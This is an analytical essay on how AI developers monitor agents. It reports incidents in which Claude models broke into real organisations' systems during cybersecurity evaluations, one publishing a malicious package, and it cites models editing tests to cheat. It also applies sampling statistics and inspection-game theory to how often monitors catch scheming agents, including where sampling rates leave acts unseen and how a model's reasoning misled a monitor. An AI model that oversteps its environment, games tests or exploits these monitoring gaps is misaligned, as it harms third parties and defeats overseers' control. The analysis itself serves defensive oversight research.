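### The evaluation incidents

Anthropic's largest retrospective searches began after OpenAI disclosed, on 21 July 2026, that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data. Anthropic then decided to check its own cybersecurity evaluations, in which a model has to break into a simulated system and retrieve a hidden piece of information.

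Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In one incident, a model mistook a real company for its fictional target. In another, a model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran.

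The earliest of these incidents dated from April. Anthropic started looking on 23 July and found all three in about a day, so the computing needed for a search was probably not the main obstacle. Nobody had given those transcripts enough attention. Anthropic later acknowledged that its monitoring had missed evaluations, especially those run with third parties. It had watched some high-risk evaluations live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the intrusions either.

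The incidents also weaken the argument that repeated misbehaviour will soon be detected. Four of the six runs attacked the same company, and none of the four was found until the July review. Anthropic was monitoring this area lightly, so the argument may hold better for its ordinary coding agents. But it holds only if the repeated attempts happen where monitors read reasonably often.

In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, asked whether Anthropic could now affirm that there had been only three incidents. In September, Anthropic (2026) disclosed a fourth, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had also broken into third-party systems, in January. The July search had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and it missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered these runs in August, about seven months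 after the incident, while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

Anthropic only then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including evaluations outside cybersecurity, training environments and the logs of agents started by other agents. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar or worse severity.

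This is fairly good evidence that Anthropic hadn't overlooked many other serious intrusions over the internet in those records, but much weaker evidence about other kinds of harm. An agent that quietly damaged the code it was working on, without going online, might never have reached the second stage.

#### Did the incidents fall on traffic sampled at 0.2%?

There is reason to doubt the commentary's claim that all the cybersecurity incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating happened on traffic that the company sampled at 0.2%. If true, the claim would link a particular sampling rate to a particular failure. But the commentary also says that Anthropic raised the rating primarily because of the July runs at AISI. AISI carried out those runs itself, while the 0.2% rate applies to Anthropic's internal traffic.

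The 0.2% figure could still be right for the incidents in Anthropic's own evaluations. Anthropic confirmed in its August post that it generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, but didn't give the sample's size. It is therefore safe to conclude that light monitoring left the incidents undiscovered for months, but not that the monitoring rate was 0.2%.

#### Would the monitors have noticed?

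Anthropic later ran part of its offline monitoring over the transcripts of the first three incidents, using the Claude Opus 4.8 monitor and the second-stage filter from the August report. Anthropic found that reading the transcripts would have been enough in some cases but not all:

| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 attacks a company it mistook for its target | Caught; the monitor flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
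| An internal research model breaks into a company's application | Caught, but probably only because the model noticed the harm and wrote about it |
| Claude Mythos 5 publishes a malicious package | Probably missed; the monitor flagged about 1% of actions |

In the third incident, the model's written reasoning treated the environment as a simulation, and the monitor accepted this. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions. More context can therefore make a monitor worse if some of it comes from the agent being monitored. Written reasoning can still help monitors, since it exposed the internal research model.

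Three incidents are too few to estimate recall, but they are unusually informative because they happened during agents' real work rather than in tests. Anthropic found no sign that the models had tried to evade oversight, so a model that did try could be harder to catch.

### How the companies have expanded monitoring

Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had extended offline monitoring to most other forms of internal work by agents that use its most advanced models. For its evaluations, it had also built a real-time classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment or unexpected internet access. If the classifier flags an action, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A similar classifier now runs in higher-risk training environments, with changes meant to avoid teaching models to evade it.

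Outside organisations test Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards, and Anthropic also asked them to monitor each run continuously. The monitor must be given the exercise's rules, and any violation should end the run. To prevent more cases like the deleted jobs, the company is building controls that stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

By September, Anthropic had added another offline classifier with instructions aimed at incidents like the four it had found. In Anthropic's tests, the new real-time monitors reliably caught the behaviour in the known incidents. That check was necessary, but the company had built the monitors in response to those same incidents, so it is not yet known how well they will detect kinds of misbehaviour they weren't designed to catch.

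Anthropic has a more ambitious plan to reach what it calls an "eyes on everything" state before its models can greatly speed up AI research. It would keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to analyse them for problems caused by people as well as by AI systems. thezvi judges that Anthropic isn't close to achieving this and that it wouldn't be sufficient anyway. It would still address the failure in the deleted-jobs case, where the missing log hampered the investigation as much as the missing monitor did.

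According to the commentary, Anthropic is also moving towards keeping customers' data for 30 days when they use its most capable models, which would let its monitors look back over earlier requests. Customers who had arranged for Anthropic to keep none of their data would lose some privacy.

For models that work over long periods, OpenAI says its monitor can now pause a session and ask the user to check it. The user can let the agent continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which a model had previously misbehaved and found that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions. It judged all the missed actions to be of low severity. Sending alerts to users also spreads review beyond a small specialist team, though a user who wants the task finished may be quicker to dismiss an alarm.

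### What the published figures leave out

GovAI's complaint that outsiders can't judge the whole process from these disclosures came before Anthropic's August report, so some of what it asked for has since appeared. The table compares its five recommended disclosures with what the companies have made public:

| GovAI's recommendation | What is public |
|---|---|
| The share of outputs monitored in each type of deployment | Anthropic's rates by type of traffic; OpenAI's coverage of internal coding |
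| The share of synthetic attacks that reach human review | Some results on what Anthropic's second stage discards |
| The share of those that reviewers escalate | No published test of the reviewers, according to Pistillo and colleagues |
| The time between an attack and its detection | Dates for individual incidents |
| Synthetic attacks that resemble real ones | Anthropic's tests on the transcripts of three real incidents |

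Anthropic has gone furthest on the first recommendation, but readers can't calculate an overall share from sampling rates without knowing how much traffic falls into each category. Suppose a company divides its traffic into two categories and samples them at 25% and 0.2%. It reads about 20% of the total if 80% of its traffic is in the first category, but about 5% if 80% is in the second.

The results on Anthropic's second stage matter more because they support GovAI's objection to reporting only how often monitors flag an attack. A monitor might flag nearly every synthetic attack while the next stage discards most of those flags before a person reviews them.

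The incidents in Anthropic's evaluations suggest a much longer delay before harm is discovered than an average for routine alerts would. OpenAI has said that severe cases go to human review within 30 minutes, but that describes the process only after the monitor has flagged something. Harm that no monitor reads can go undiscovered for months, as it did in the January incident, and an average based only on detected cases leaves out whatever is still undiscovered.

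OpenAI has partly answered the criticism that its monitor had only matched what employees noticed. A reader of its March announcement asked how the company tested the monitor against attacks designed to evade it. A member of the monitoring team replied that agents would have to plan such an attack first, and that the monitor should detect the planning in the near term because current models reveal a lot in their written reasoning. The team member added that testing the monitor against deliberately evasive models was a high priority. The argument is reasonable for models that do reveal their plans, but it isn't a measurement, and in the Mythos 5 incident a monitor read an agent's reasoning and still drew the wrong conclusion.

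Publishing more also has a drawback, because an adversary could use the sampling rates for each type of traffic to find where monitors read least. In the same discussion, the OpenAI team member argued that making monitoring an industry norm was more important, since other companies seemed to be doing less.

Outside investigators can examine details that a company has good reason not to publish. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate its four incidents over an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the period when they occurred. Anthropic employees may share confidential information with METR. In an investigation on those terms, METR could measure how often test attacks reach a reviewer and publish the result without revealing which traffic the monitors read least.

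## What can random sampling guarantee?

If a developer picks transcripts at random, it can calculate, without knowing where the harmful acts are, how likely it is to miss a given number of them. The chance of missing every instance is low when an agent repeats its misconduct many times, but much higher when it misbehaves only once.

### How many acts it takes

Suppose an agent commits *k* harmful acts, each in a separate transcript. The monitor reads each transcript with probability *p* (the sampling rate) and recognises a harmful act that it reads with probability *r* (its recall). It therefore catches any one act with probability *pr* and misses it with probability 1 − *pr*. If the acts are independent of each other, it misses all of them with probability (1 − *pr*)^*k*, so:

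*chance of catching at least one act = 1 − (1 − pr)^k*

The table applies this to the four partial sampling rates that *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists:

| Sampling rate | Chance of catching at least one of 10 acts (perfect recall) | Acts needed for a 95% chance (perfect recall) | Acts needed for a 95% chance (50% recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 94% | 11 | 23 |
| 5% | 40% | 59 | 119 |
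| 0.2% | 2% | 1,497 | 2,995 |
| 0.02% | 0.2% | 14,978 | 29,956 |

The number of acts needed for a 95% chance of catching at least one is roughly 3 divided by *pr*, so halving the recall has the same effect as halving the sampling rate. The *r* can also stand for everything that happens after the monitor reads a transcript, including the later filters and the human reviewers. At the invented company in the first section, where the whole process caught a single act 16.2% of the time, an agent would have to commit 17 acts before that chance reached 95%.

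For a single act, the formula reduces to *pr*, which can't exceed the sampling rate. Even a perfect monitor that reads 5% of transcripts will miss a single decisive act 95% of the time. Sampling therefore works reasonably well against an agent that habitually fakes its test results, but poorly against one that needs to leak a password only once.

Even when the agent misbehaves repeatedly, the monitor catches it only after some of the harm has happened. On average, the agent will have committed 1/(*pr*) acts by the time the monitor catches one. With perfect recall, that is 20 acts at a 5% sampling rate and 500 at a 0.2% rate. A developer might accept 20 acts if they are small lapses rather than thefts of customer data.

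Anthropic's argument that monitors would have many chances to notice a catastrophic plan also depends on the sampling rate. If "many" means a few dozen, the argument is strong at a 25% sampling rate and weak at 0.2%.

The formula gives too high a figure if the acts aren't independent. Suppose the monitor samples whole sessions at 5%, and an agent commits ten acts in one session. The monitor will read either all ten or none, so its chance of catching the agent is at most 5%, not the 40% the formula gives. Blind spots cause a similar problem. A monitor that always recognises half the kinds of harm and never recognises the rest has an average recall of 50%, but it will never catch an agent that keeps repeating a kind it doesn't recognise.

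### How nuclear inspectors choose a sample

Inspectors checking a fixed stock of items can work out in advance how many to check. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does this when it verifies that countries haven't diverted nuclear material from peaceful uses. A plant operator might remove material from some containers and leave the accounts unchanged. As IAEA (2022) explains in the *Safeguards Glossary*, inspectors can detect this only by measuring the containers the material came from.

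The agency's basic formula for the sample size is:

*n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))*

Here *N* is the number of items in the stock, *D* is the number of altered items and *β* is the chance of missing all of them that the inspectors will tolerate. A random sample of *n* items misses any particular item with probability 1 − *n*/*N*. If each altered item is missed independently, the sample misses all of them with probability (1 − *n*/*N*)^*D*. Setting this equal to *β* and solving for *n* gives the formula. This is the earlier detection formula with a sampling rate of *n*/*N* and perfect recall.

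Suppose a store holds 1,000 containers, ten of them altered, and the inspectors accept a 5% chance of missing all ten. The agency's formula gives a sample size of 258.9, which they round up to 259. The exact answer is 258. It is lower because inspectors don't measure the same container twice, so every intact container they check makes the next one more likely to be altered. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that the formula's result never exceeds the exact sample size by more than three items in any case relevant to safeguards.

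The sample size depends heavily on how many items are altered:

| Items in stock | Altered items | Items to check (5% chance of missing all) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 950 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 259 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 30 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | About 258,900 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 300 |

A few hundred random checks will probably find at least one altered item if 1% of the items are altered, whether the stock holds a thousand items or a million. But if only ten items are altered, the number of checks needed grows with the size of the stock.

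Inspectors often accept less than a 95% chance of detection. The glossary gives 20%, 50% and 90% as common levels, which would mean checking 23, 67 or 206 of the 1,000 containers in the example. It also notes that the real chance of detection may be lower, because a measurement may fail to identify an altered container. If inspectors identified only half of the altered containers they measured, they would need to check about 518 to keep the chance of missing them all at 5%. If they identified only a fifth, even measuring all 1,000 would give them an 89% chance of finding at least one.

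#### Where the number of altered items comes from

Nuclear inspectors can calculate *D* rather than guess it, by dividing the amount of missing material they want to be able to detect by the amount in a typical item. In a worked example from an IAEA technical manual (1982), a uranium fuel plant has 12,000 items of 20 kg each, and the inspectors want to detect a loss of 1,500 kg. A diverter would have to empty 75 items, so the inspectors need to check 470 items to have only a 5% chance of missing all 75.

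A diverter could instead take a little from each of many items to evade a quick test. If the quick test misses losses of up to 20% of an item, the diverter must alter at least 375 items to collect 1,500 kg. The inspectors then need to measure only 96 items carefully. Subtler diversion requires altering more items, so inspectors can sample fewer of them, which partly offsets the expense of the more careful measurements.

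Spreading the theft across the plant doesn't help the diverter much either. The manual divides the plant's 67,730 items into seven groups and chooses each group's sample as if the whole 1,500 kg were missing from that group, which takes 994 checks in total. In one of the manual's scenarios, the diverter takes material from five groups. The inspectors have a 30% chance of finding nothing wrong in each of the two groups that lose the most, but these chances multiply across groups, so the overall chance of missing the theft is 4.4%. IAEA also treats the problem as a contest in which the diverter chooses the plan that is hardest to detect, and arrives at almost the same sample sizes.

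AI developers usually have no equivalent of the 1,500 kg. An agent might need to change only one line of code to create a serious security hole, so *D* could be 1. The developer would then have to read 950 of every 1,000 transcripts to have a 95% chance of finding it.

Some kinds of harm require many transcripts. One is distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's outputs to copy its abilities. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* counts a distillation attack as successful only if it involves roughly 10,000 or more transcripts, among other criteria. A monitor that read a random 0.1% of all transcripts and recognised half of the relevant ones it read would have a 99% chance of noticing at least one of the 10,000. But each request may look ordinary on its own, and if the monitor recognised only 1% of the relevant ones it read, that chance would fall to about 10%.

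### When a sample turns up nothing

When a developer's monitors find no violations in a random sample, the rule of three estimates how common violations could still be. If *n* random samples contain none, the violation rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who reported a series of more than 30 operations without complications.

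The rule comes from the same arithmetic as the detection formula. If a share *q* of all transcripts is harmful, the chance that *n* random transcripts include no harmful ones is (1 − *q*)^*n*. For small *q*, this falls to 5% when *qn* is about 3. "95% confidence" means that if the true rate were 3/*n* or higher, a random sample of *n* transcripts would contain a harmful one at least about 95% of the time.

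A clean random sample of 1,000 transcripts therefore puts the rate of harmful transcripts below 0.3%, which still allows almost 3,000 in a million. A developer would need a clean sample of about three million transcripts to bring the limit down to one in a million.

The rule assumes that the inspector recognises every violation in the sample. With recall *r*, the limit becomes 3/(*nr*), so 1,000 clean transcripts from a monitor with 50% recall would only put the rate below 0.6%. Low recall can make even a very large clean sample weak evidence. OpenAI's monitor, for instance, raised no alert for coherent scheming on real work in tens of millions of sessions. Ten million such sessions would put the rate below 3 in 10 million if the monitor detected every case, but only below 3 in 100,000 if it detected 1% of them.

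The limit is also a poor substitute for a best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using it as one can backfire in later calculations, even if it seems cautious. Suppose a developer has found nothing in 100 ordinary chats and nothing in 10,000 sessions where agents controlled a sensitive computing cluster. The rule gives limits of 3% for the chats and 0.03% for the cluster. If the developer assigned reviewers by these limits, it would move them to the chats simply because it had read so few. The paper recommends using what is already known about each kind of event, along with the full range of uncertainty. Here, the developer already knows that a chat without tools can't delete anything.

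### Uniform or risk-weighted sampling?

Uniform sampling gives every transcript the same chance of selection. The draw should also be random. The IAEA lists systematic sampling, such as checking every fifth item, as an alternative, but an agent that worked out the interval could misbehave only in transcripts that would not be checked.

Risk-weighted sampling reads more of the work where harm seems likelier, which can make a limited budget go much further. Suppose a developer has 100,000 transcripts and can read 5,000. It considers 10,000 of them risky and believes there is a 90% chance that a particular harmful act is among those. With perfect recall, its chances of catching the act are:

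| How the developer spends 5,000 reads | If its estimate is right | If the adversary hides the act in low-risk work |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly | 5% | 5% |
| All on the risky transcripts | 45% | 0% |
| 4,500 on the risky transcripts, 500 uniformly | 41% | 0.5% |

Concentrating on the risky transcripts makes detection nine times as likely if the developer is right about where the harm is. Setting aside a tenth of the reads for uniform sampling lowers the chance of detection by about four percentage points, but it leaves no part of the work completely unread.

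Screening people in proportion to suspicion can waste checks even when the adversary doesn't react. William Press's paper *Strong profiling not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* considers airport-style screening, in which inspectors may choose someone they have already cleared. Let *s* be the chance that a particular person is the wrongdoer, and *c* the chance that any one check falls on that person. Inspectors need 1/*c* checks on average to reach that person, so the expected number of checks needed to find the wrongdoer is the sum of *s*/*c* over everyone. If inspectors make *c* equal to *s*, every term is 1 and the sum is the number of people. Uniform screening gives the same total, so screening in proportion to suspicion gains nothing, because inspectors recheck the same innocent suspects too often.

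The best choice is to make *c* proportional to the square root of *s*. In an example from Scientific American's *Face Value*, someone nine times as likely as the average traveller to be a terrorist would be screened three times as often. If ten people in a group of 100 were each nine times as suspicious as each of the others, the square-root rule would cut the expected number of checks from 100 to 80. Scientific American notes that the rule would require accurate probabilities, which are hard to get.

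A developer that stores transcripts can avoid reading the same one twice, so its problem is somewhat different. If its suspicions are sound, it would do better to read a fixed set of transcripts in order from most to least suspicious. The square-root rule is more relevant when a developer keeps checking the same accounts or agents without using what it learned from earlier checks.

#### When the audited system doesn't react

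Targeting works especially well when the system doesn't change in response to the auditor's tests. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (Li, Bi and Ding, 2026) considers an auditor who has records from an older system and can run only a few trials to estimate how well a new agent will perform. Its method, CAD, directs these trials towards situations that the new agent would often meet but the old records rarely cover.

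CAD compares how often the new agent would take each action in each situation (*d*) with how often the auditor's combined data includes it (*q*). It chooses trial runs that minimize the sum of *d*²/*q*. If the agent often does something that the data almost never includes, *q* is close to zero and the sum becomes very large, so CAD strongly favors runs that fill the gap. It updates its plan after each round.

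Li and colleagues compared CAD with trial runs that included random actions and with simply running the new agent. The table shows the error in the estimated performance. The error measures differ between tests, so the figures are comparable only within a row:

| Test | Old records | Trial runs | Random actions | Running the new agent | CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid with a wall | 100 | 5 | 8.49 | 0.74 | 0.09 |
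| Simulated lunar landing | 1,000 | 50 | 162 | 75 | 28 |
| Driving simulator with Waymo data | 1,000 | 50 | 3.14 | 2.34 | 1.13 |

Running the new agent is the closest equivalent to uniform sampling, because it produces a random sample of the agent's normal behaviour. CAD still had a much lower error in these tests. CAD's advantage shrank with larger budgets, and in one driving test with 500 old records and 100 trial runs, running the new agent did slightly better.

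These results assume that the auditor knows how likely the agent is to take each action, and that the agent doesn't change its behaviour in response to the audit. The old records have gaps because the older system behaved differently, not because anyone was hiding something in them. CAD also estimates average performance, which a single disastrous act might hardly affect. Li and colleagues leave estimates of the worst outcomes to future work.

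#### Why keep some uniform sampling?

Uniform sampling limits how much a scheming model gains by moving harm into work that its developer considers low-risk. However, the 500 uniform reads in the earlier example would have only a 0.5% chance of catching a single hidden act. Repeated acts are easier to catch, but the model would have to commit 598 of them before the chance of catching at least one reached 95%.

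However, uniform sampling isn't always the best strategy against people or systems that react to auditing. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) models participants who may misreport their type to an auditor with a fixed budget. If the budget is below a certain threshold, everyone claims to be the highest type, and the auditor's best strategy is to use every check on that claim. This works because the auditor can predict where the false reports will be. A developer that can't predict where an agent will hide harm has a stronger reason to spread out some of its checks.

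A better argument for uniform sampling may be that it tests the developer's assumptions about what is risky. If monitors read only suspicious work, they will find harm only there, and the results will seem to confirm those assumptions. A random sample of the remaining work can reveal harm where the developer didn't expect it.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) studied simulated agents scored by an automated judge whose errors varied with the kind of episode. Correcting the judge with 600 human labels left an average error of 0.188, partly because the groups with enough labels held only about 21% of the episodes that mattered. Even 4,800 labels left an error of 0.077. When people instead labelled a uniform random 12% of the episodes that mattered, the error fell to about 0.02, because the sample came from the same episodes the judge had to score. The random sample may have needed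 more labels, but the paper doesn't give the total number of episodes.

A developer can combine uniform and risk-weighted sampling without biasing its estimates, as long as every transcript has a known, nonzero chance of selection. To estimate the total number of harmful transcripts, the developer counts each one it finds as 1 divided by its chance of selection. One found at a 25% sampling rate counts as four, and one found at 0.2% counts as 500. An estimate from a single discovery is very rough. Even if inspection catches every harmful transcript in the sample, finding one at a 0.2% rate is compatible with a true total of anywhere from about 13 to 2,800. If the developer never samples a category of work, no weighting can reveal how much harm is in it.

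## Where should a few inspections go when the opponent plans around them?

A developer can use the detection formula to calculate how likely a random sample is to catch harmful acts that are already there. But a violator who knows about the inspections can choose whether and when to act. Game theorists, who use mathematics to study decisions whose results depend on what others decide, call this an inspection game. In it, an inspector with only a few inspections faces someone who is supposed to follow the rules but would gain by breaking them.

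Inspection games began with Cold War arms control. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) studied an inspector who could examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as products from a weapons assembly line or tremors that might be secret nuclear tests. Dresher assumed that the other side might try to avoid detection by tampering with whatever the inspector was sampling. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (Kolokoltsov and Yang, 2015) reports that researchers have since applied such games to tax, accounting and pollution.

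In *On the Inspection Game*, Ferguson and Melolidakis describe Dresher's game as a contest between a customs inspector and a smuggler. The smuggler knows how many inspections the inspector has and learns of each one as it happens.

### Two periods and one inspection

In the smallest interesting case, the inspector has one inspection to use over two periods, and the violator can break the rules at most once. An inspection always catches a violation that happens in the same period. The inspector scores +1 for a catch, −1 for an undetected violation and 0 if there is no violation. The violator's score is the negative of the inspector's.

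Any fixed schedule fails because the violator acts in whichever of the two periods the inspector leaves uninspected. The inspector then scores −1.

The table shows the inspector's score for each combination of choices in the first period:

| | Violator complies first | Violator acts first |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects first | −1 | +1 |
| Inspector waits | 0 | −1 |

The top-left entry is −1 because the inspector has no inspections left for the second period, so the violator can then act safely. The entry below it is 0 because the inspector still has the inspection and only one period remains, so the violator would certainly be caught and does better to comply.

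Now let the inspector inspect first with probability *p*. If the violator complies at first, the inspector's average score is −*p*. If the violator acts at once, it is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. The violator will choose whichever is worse for the inspector, so the inspector does best by making the two equal:

*−p = 2p − 1, so p = 1/3*

The inspector should therefore inspect first with probability 1/3 and otherwise wait. The average score is then −1/3 whatever the violator does, and game theorists call this the value of the game. Inspecting first with probability 1/2 would be worse, because the violator could wait and lower the average to −1/2. The inspector should favour waiting because an unused inspection still protects the second period.

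The violator has to randomise for the same reason. If it always acted first, the inspector would always inspect first. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its own strategy alone, the violator also acts first with probability 1/3. The inspector then catches a violation with probability 1/9 and misses one with probability 4/9. No violation occurs with the remaining probability of 4/9.

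### The general recursion

Dresher solved the game for a single violation and for a violator who breaks the rules as often as possible. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) generalizes it to any number of violations with different rewards. For example, the last of several thefts might be worth the most if it gives the thief enough nuclear material for a bomb.

Let *v*(*n*, *m*, *k*) be the value of a game with *n* periods, *m* inspections and up to *k* violations left. The violator gains *r* from its next successful violation, and detection costs it *b* × *r*. In the two-period example, *r* and *b* are both 1. The inspector's score in the current period is then:

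| | Violator complies | Violator acts |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects | *v*(*n* − 1, *m* − 1, *k*) | *b* × *r* |
| Inspector doesn't inspect | *v*(*n* − 1, *m*, *k*) | *v*(*n* − 1, *m*, *k* − 1) − *r* |

In the top left, the game continues with one fewer period and one fewer inspection. In the top right, the inspector catches the violator and the game ends. In the bottom left, a period passes but the inspector keeps all its remaining inspections. In the bottom right, the violator collects its reward and has one fewer violation left to carry out.

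The calculation stops in two cases. If the inspector has enough inspections for every remaining period, the violator complies and the value is 0. If no inspections remain, the violator takes every reward it still can. Anyone can work backwards from these cases, solving each table in the same way as the two-period one.

There is also a direct formula. Write C(*n*, *i*) for the number of ways to choose *i* things from *n*, and let *s*(*n*, *m*) be the sum of C(*n*, *i*) × *b*^(*m* − *i*) for *i* from 0 to *m*. The inspector should inspect in the current period with probability:

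*p = s(n − 1, m − 1) / s(n, m)*

For the two-period example, this gives 1/(1 + 2), or 1/3. If the violator can act only once, for a reward of 1, its expected gain is C(*n* − 1, *m*)/*s*(*n*, *m*). The table applies both formulas to ten periods:

| Inspections | Chance of inspecting first (*b* = 0) | Violator's expected gain (*b* = 0) | Chance of inspecting first (*b* = 1) | Violator's expected gain (*b* = 1) |
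|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.90 | 9% | 0.82 |
| 5 | 50% | 0.50 | 40% | 0.20 |
| 8 | 80% | 0.20 | 50% | 0.01 |

When *b* is 0, a detected violator loses only the chance to continue. The inspector should then choose every set of *m* periods with equal probability, which is ordinary uniform sampling. When detection also carries a penalty, the violator has much less to gain under the same number of inspections, and the inspector can keep more of them in reserve.

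The formula for *p* doesn't include *k* or *r*, so the inspector can follow the best strategy without knowing how many violations have already gone unnoticed. This matters in practice because a monitor has no record of what was in the transcripts it skipped. But von Stengel proves that the strategy is independent of earlier violations only if the penalty is proportional to the reward. A developer might impose the same penalty, withdrawing the model, for a stolen password and a faked test result. The best inspection rate could then depend on earlier violations that the developer never saw.

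### Why announce the policy?

Inspectors often prefer compliance to catching a violation. *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game* (Maschler, 1966) incorporates this preference into the theory and has the inspector announce a random policy in advance. The other side can't openly threaten to break the rules because it has already promised to obey them.

In inspector leadership, the inspector announces the probability of an inspection and commits to it, but doesn't reveal which periods the random draw will select. For example, the inspector could spin a roulette wheel whose odds the other side can verify.

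Suppose that in the two-period game the inspector scores −0.5 for a catch instead of 1, with everything else unchanged. Without commitment, the inspector still inspects in the first period with probability 1/3, because that probability depends only on the violator's payoffs. But the violator now acts in the first period two-thirds of the time, and the inspector's average score is about −0.67.

Now suppose the inspector commits to inspecting first with probability 0.35. A violator that acts at once expects 0.65 − 0.35, or 0.30. One that complies at first expects 0.35, the chance that the inspector has no inspection left for the second period. The violator therefore complies in the first period, and the inspector's average score improves to −0.35. By committing to a probability just above 1/3, the inspector can get as close as it likes to −1/3.

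Announcing the policy gives the violator no advantage here, because the inspector chose the odds assuming the violator would work them out. A secret policy might still make violations harder to plan, but it won't deter a violator who wrongly believes inspections are rare.

The commitment has to be credible. If everyone complies, the inspector will be tempted to save money by inspecting less, and a potential violator who expects this has less reason to comply. A developer whose monitors have found nothing for months would face the same temptation. Software that makes the random draws and keeps a log outsiders can check could make the developer's promise more believable.

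Leadership also has a limited effect in this model. The violator complies while inspections remain and breaks the rules as soon as they run out. In the two-period game with a probability just above 1/3, the violator still breaks the rules about a third of the time.

#### How much must the violator stand to lose?

Leadership in von Stengel's model requires that detection leave the violator no better off than compliance would (*b* of at least 0). An extra penalty isn't strictly necessary, because detection ends the game and a violator may comply now to keep its chance of acting later. But a violator with no later opportunity has to fear a real loss to be deterred. Ikle (1960) similarly argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* that the risk of detection may not deter a country unless it expects the consequences to outweigh what it would gain.

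Kolokoltsov and Yang give a one-period example in which a violator gains 2 if undetected and loses 1 if detected. The violator breaks even when the chance of inspection is 2/3, so only a higher chance deters violation. If the loss were 4, any chance above 1/3 would be enough.

If the chance of detection is *c*, a one-off violation is not worthwhile if the loss from detection is more than (1 − *c*)/*c* times the gain from success. With perfect recall, the loss must be more than 3 times the gain at a 25% sampling rate, 19 times at 5% and 499 times at 0.2%. With 50% recall, the multiple at a 5% sampling rate rises from 19 to 39. At low sampling rates, an announced policy can therefore deter one-off violations only if the violator fears a loss much larger than the gain.

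### Auditing false claims

The April 2026 paper *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* extends this kind of reasoning to large numbers of possible violators. Its "agents" are people or firms, such as applicants for benefits or credit, rather than AI systems. They may misreport their type (such as their income bracket) to get a larger payment. The auditor commits in advance to a rule for how often it will check each claim, and it fines applicants whose claims it finds to be false. The paper assumes that applicants settle into whichever equilibrium is worst for the auditor.

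In an example with 1,000 applicants, half are low-type and half are high-type. A low claim pays 1, a high claim pays 2, and the fine for a false high claim is 4. If the auditor checks high claims with probability *p*, a low-type applicant expects 2 − 4*p* from lying and gets 1 from being honest. Lying therefore has the higher expected payoff when *p* is below 1/4.

If all 1,000 applicants claim to be of the high type, the auditor needs more than 250 checks to make lying unprofitable. In general, the threshold is:

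*number of applicants × (highest payment − next highest payment) / fine for a false highest claim*

At or below this budget, everyone claiming to be the highest type is an equilibrium, however the auditor spreads its checks. For example, 200 checks cover only 20% of 1,000 claims, which leaves a liar with an expected payoff of 1.2. But honesty would also be stable with this budget. If only the 500 genuine high types made the claim, the same 200 checks would cover 40% of them, and a liar's expected payoff would be just 0.4. The small budget can therefore sustain existing honesty but can't restore it once everyone claims to be the highest type.

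Raising the fine from 4 to 8 would halve the threshold to 125 checks. The paper proves that when the auditor pays for each check, a higher fine never leaves the auditor worse off, because the auditor can cut checks in proportion and keep the same deterrent.

#### How the auditor finds the best policy

When checks have a price and there is no fixed budget, the algorithm considers each possible cut-off between types that lie and types that stay honest, together with each false claim the liars might make. For each combination, it sets the chance of checking a claim at:

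*(payment for the claim − what a liar can expect) / fine for the claim*

This makes different lies about equally attractive. A small adjustment then steers the liars towards a single claim, so the auditor can predict what they will do. The algorithm tries expected gains for the liars just above and just below the points where honest types would change their minds, and keeps the policy with the best worst-case result. With 200 types, it compares at most 40,000 policies.

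An exact optimum may not exist. At a checking probability of exactly 1/4 in the two-type example, low types are indifferent between lying and telling the truth, so they might all lie. With payoffs given in the paper, the auditor's worst-case result is 0.25 per applicant at that probability, but almost 1.875 just above it. An auditor should therefore leave a margin above the threshold. Sometimes the best policy also tolerates a few lies, because the extra checks needed to eliminate them would reduce the auditor's payoff more than the lies do.

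For AI monitoring, the formula suggests that a developer can safely publish different sampling rates only if the lowest rates cover the work where a violator would gain least. The budget threshold is harder to apply. Human reviewers can check only a fixed amount of work, so if many copies of a model misbehaved in the same week, each would be less likely to be checked. However, a developer that caught one copy could investigate or withdraw all of them, whereas catching one dishonest applicant doesn't expose the rest. The threshold may therefore be too pessimistic for copies of one model. But the paper also assumes that every check reveals the truth, which AI monitors can't guarantee.

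### Do the assumptions fit AI monitoring?

#### Does a model respond to penalties?

Some models behave better when they expect an inspection, but others don't react. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave models 20 coding tasks in which one of five tests contradicted the instructions, so no honest solution could pass them all. In half the runs, the prompt added that a human auditor would review every file change. The table shows how often each model cheated by editing the tests or writing code to satisfy the faulty one:

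| Model | No mention of an auditor | Auditor mentioned |
|---|---|---|
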